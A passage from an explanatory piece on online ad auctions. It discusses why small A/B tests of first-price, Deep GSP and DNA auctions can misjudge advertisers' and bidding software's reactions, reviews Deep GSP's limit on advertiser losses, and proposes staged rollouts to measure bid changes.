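In the 1% test, the advertiser pays twice as much under first prices as under second prices, so the platform might conclude that first prices double its revenue from this advertiser. But after a full switch, the advertiser would halve its bid and pay half of what it originally paid. The advertiser gains almost nothing by reacting during the test, because lowering its bid from $3.00 to $2.97 saves about a hundredth of a cent per auction.

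Advertisers have much less reason to shade their bids under Deep GSP and DNA than under first-price auctions, so the error in tests of Deep GSP and DNA should be smaller. But both change which ads win and what advertisers pay, and advertisers may also react to those changes.

Even in a long test, advertisers have little reason to change their bids if the new auction handles only a small share of traffic. Liu and colleagues also compared DNA with GSP for nearly two months. Under DNA, revenue rose by 5.7%, the click-through rate by 18.9%, the conversion rate by 14.7% and the value of goods sold by 14.5%. The gains lasted through the test, but Liu and colleagues don't state what share of traffic it covered, so we can't tell how much reason advertisers had to rebid.

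A test of one day or two weeks may also end before most advertisers have reacted, even if it covers a lot of traffic. After the switch to first prices, the average price took five weeks or more to return to normal, and bids for most of the 11 ads that Alcobendas and Zeithammer studied were still shaded too little after three months. They warn that this slow adjustment makes short A/B tests of large rule changes hard to interpret.

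### How bidding software distorts a test

Bidding software reacts faster than people, but it can make a small test misleading in other ways. Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu (2024) report in *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* that over 80% of Google's advertisers, accounting for 60% of ad spending, used automated bidding in 2023.

Suppose the software is set to average $10 per sale, and the platform tests a new auction that raises the cost to $12 in 1% of the traffic. If sales are spread evenly, the overall average rises only to $10.02, so the software hardly changes its bids. If the platform adopts the new auction everywhere, the average rises to $12, and the software lowers its bids until the cost is back to $10. The test would overestimate the revenue from full adoption.

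A fixed budget causes a different error, because the apparent gain in a test comes from money that the campaign would otherwise have spent in the old auction. Suppose a campaign spends exactly $100 a day, and the new auction doubles its spending in the 1% of traffic being tested from $1 to $2. That leaves $98 for the other 99%. The test shows revenue per page view roughly doubling, but the platform still earns $100 in total, and would earn the same after full adoption.

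A platform could reduce both errors by splitting each campaign in two, with a separate budget and bidding software for each auction. The software in the test group would then react only to the new auction's prices, as would its rivals there. With only 1% of the traffic, though, small campaigns would make too few sales for the software to adjust reliably. A larger share would help, but it would expose more advertisers to an auction that might work badly.

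In their main test, Liu and colleagues adjusted DNA until it earned the same revenue as the older score. This prevents a general price rise from being mistaken for an improvement, but individual advertisers can still pay more or less than before. If DNA charges more for ads that few people click, the software bidding for those ads would lower its bids after full adoption, which could change the balance between revenue and clicks.

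### Deep GSP's limit on advertisers' losses

Zhang and colleagues recognized that a sudden change of goal could hurt advertisers and disrupt the market. They therefore added a "smooth transition" limit to Deep GSP. For each advertiser i, training aims to satisfy

u_i(new) ≥ (1 − ε) · u_i(old)

Here u_i(new) is the advertiser's utility under the new auction, u_i(old) is its average utility under a benchmark such as the current auction, and ε is the share it may lose. If ε is 0.2, an advertiser that gains $100 on average under the benchmark should gain at least $80 under the new auction. If it gains less, the training reward drops by the shortfall times a large number.

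Zhang and colleagues tried different values of ε in an offline simulation that changed the auction's goal from revenue to clicks. The table shows advertisers' utility relative to the old auction and the platform's performance relative to training without a limit.

| Permitted loss, ε | Advertisers' utility | Platform's performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | 72.7% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 78.6% |
| 20% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
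| 30% | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| 40% | 64.8% | 96.1% |
| No limit | 64.0% | 100% |

Without the limit on losses, advertisers lost 36% of their utility. Protecting them almost completely reduced the platform's performance by 27%. The limit worked fairly accurately on average, although when it allowed a 30% loss, utility fell slightly below the permitted 70%. Such small violations are possible because training penalizes them but doesn't rule them out. In a live test, Zhang and colleagues changed the goal from clicks to revenue, and advertisers' utility again fell gradually as the limit loosened.

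An advertiser that loses little under a new auction rule probably has less reason to leave the platform or rethink its bids. But limiting advertisers' losses doesn't make truthful bidding their best choice. For example, a platform could switch to first-price auctions and give each advertiser a fixed rebate that exactly covers its loss. Every advertiser would satisfy the limit with an ε of zero, but each could still gain by bidding below its value.

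Losses can also build up under this limit if the platform resets the benchmark to the current auction each time it changes its goal. After five changes that each allow a 10% loss, an advertiser could be left with 59% (0.9⁵) of its original utility. Keeping the original auction as the benchmark would prevent this.

### How to observe reactions to a learned auction

The papers by Zhang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues report changes in revenue, clicks and sales but not in advertisers' bids, so their results can't show whether advertisers shaded their bids more, raised them or left them unchanged after either system was introduced.

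A platform could measure how advertisers respond to a learned auction by introducing it in stages, as Xandr's publishers did with first-price auctions. For example, it could switch shoes in March, furniture in May and toys in July, and compare the change in bids after each switch with the change over the same period in categories still using the old auction. Advertisers would face the new rules in every auction in a switched category, so they would have a reason to adjust their bids. The categories should share few advertisers, because otherwise advertisers could move their budgets between categories and distort the comparison.

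The platform would need to track bids for at least three months, because some DSPs were slow to adjust to first-price auctions. It should also record the targets and budgets that advertisers report, since bidding software can change its bids even when the advertiser does nothing. If the network retrains every 15 minutes, as Deep GSP did, advertisers would be responding to a rule that kept changing. Keeping one version of the network fixed in some categories would help the platform separate advertisers' response to the learned ranking from their response to its updates.
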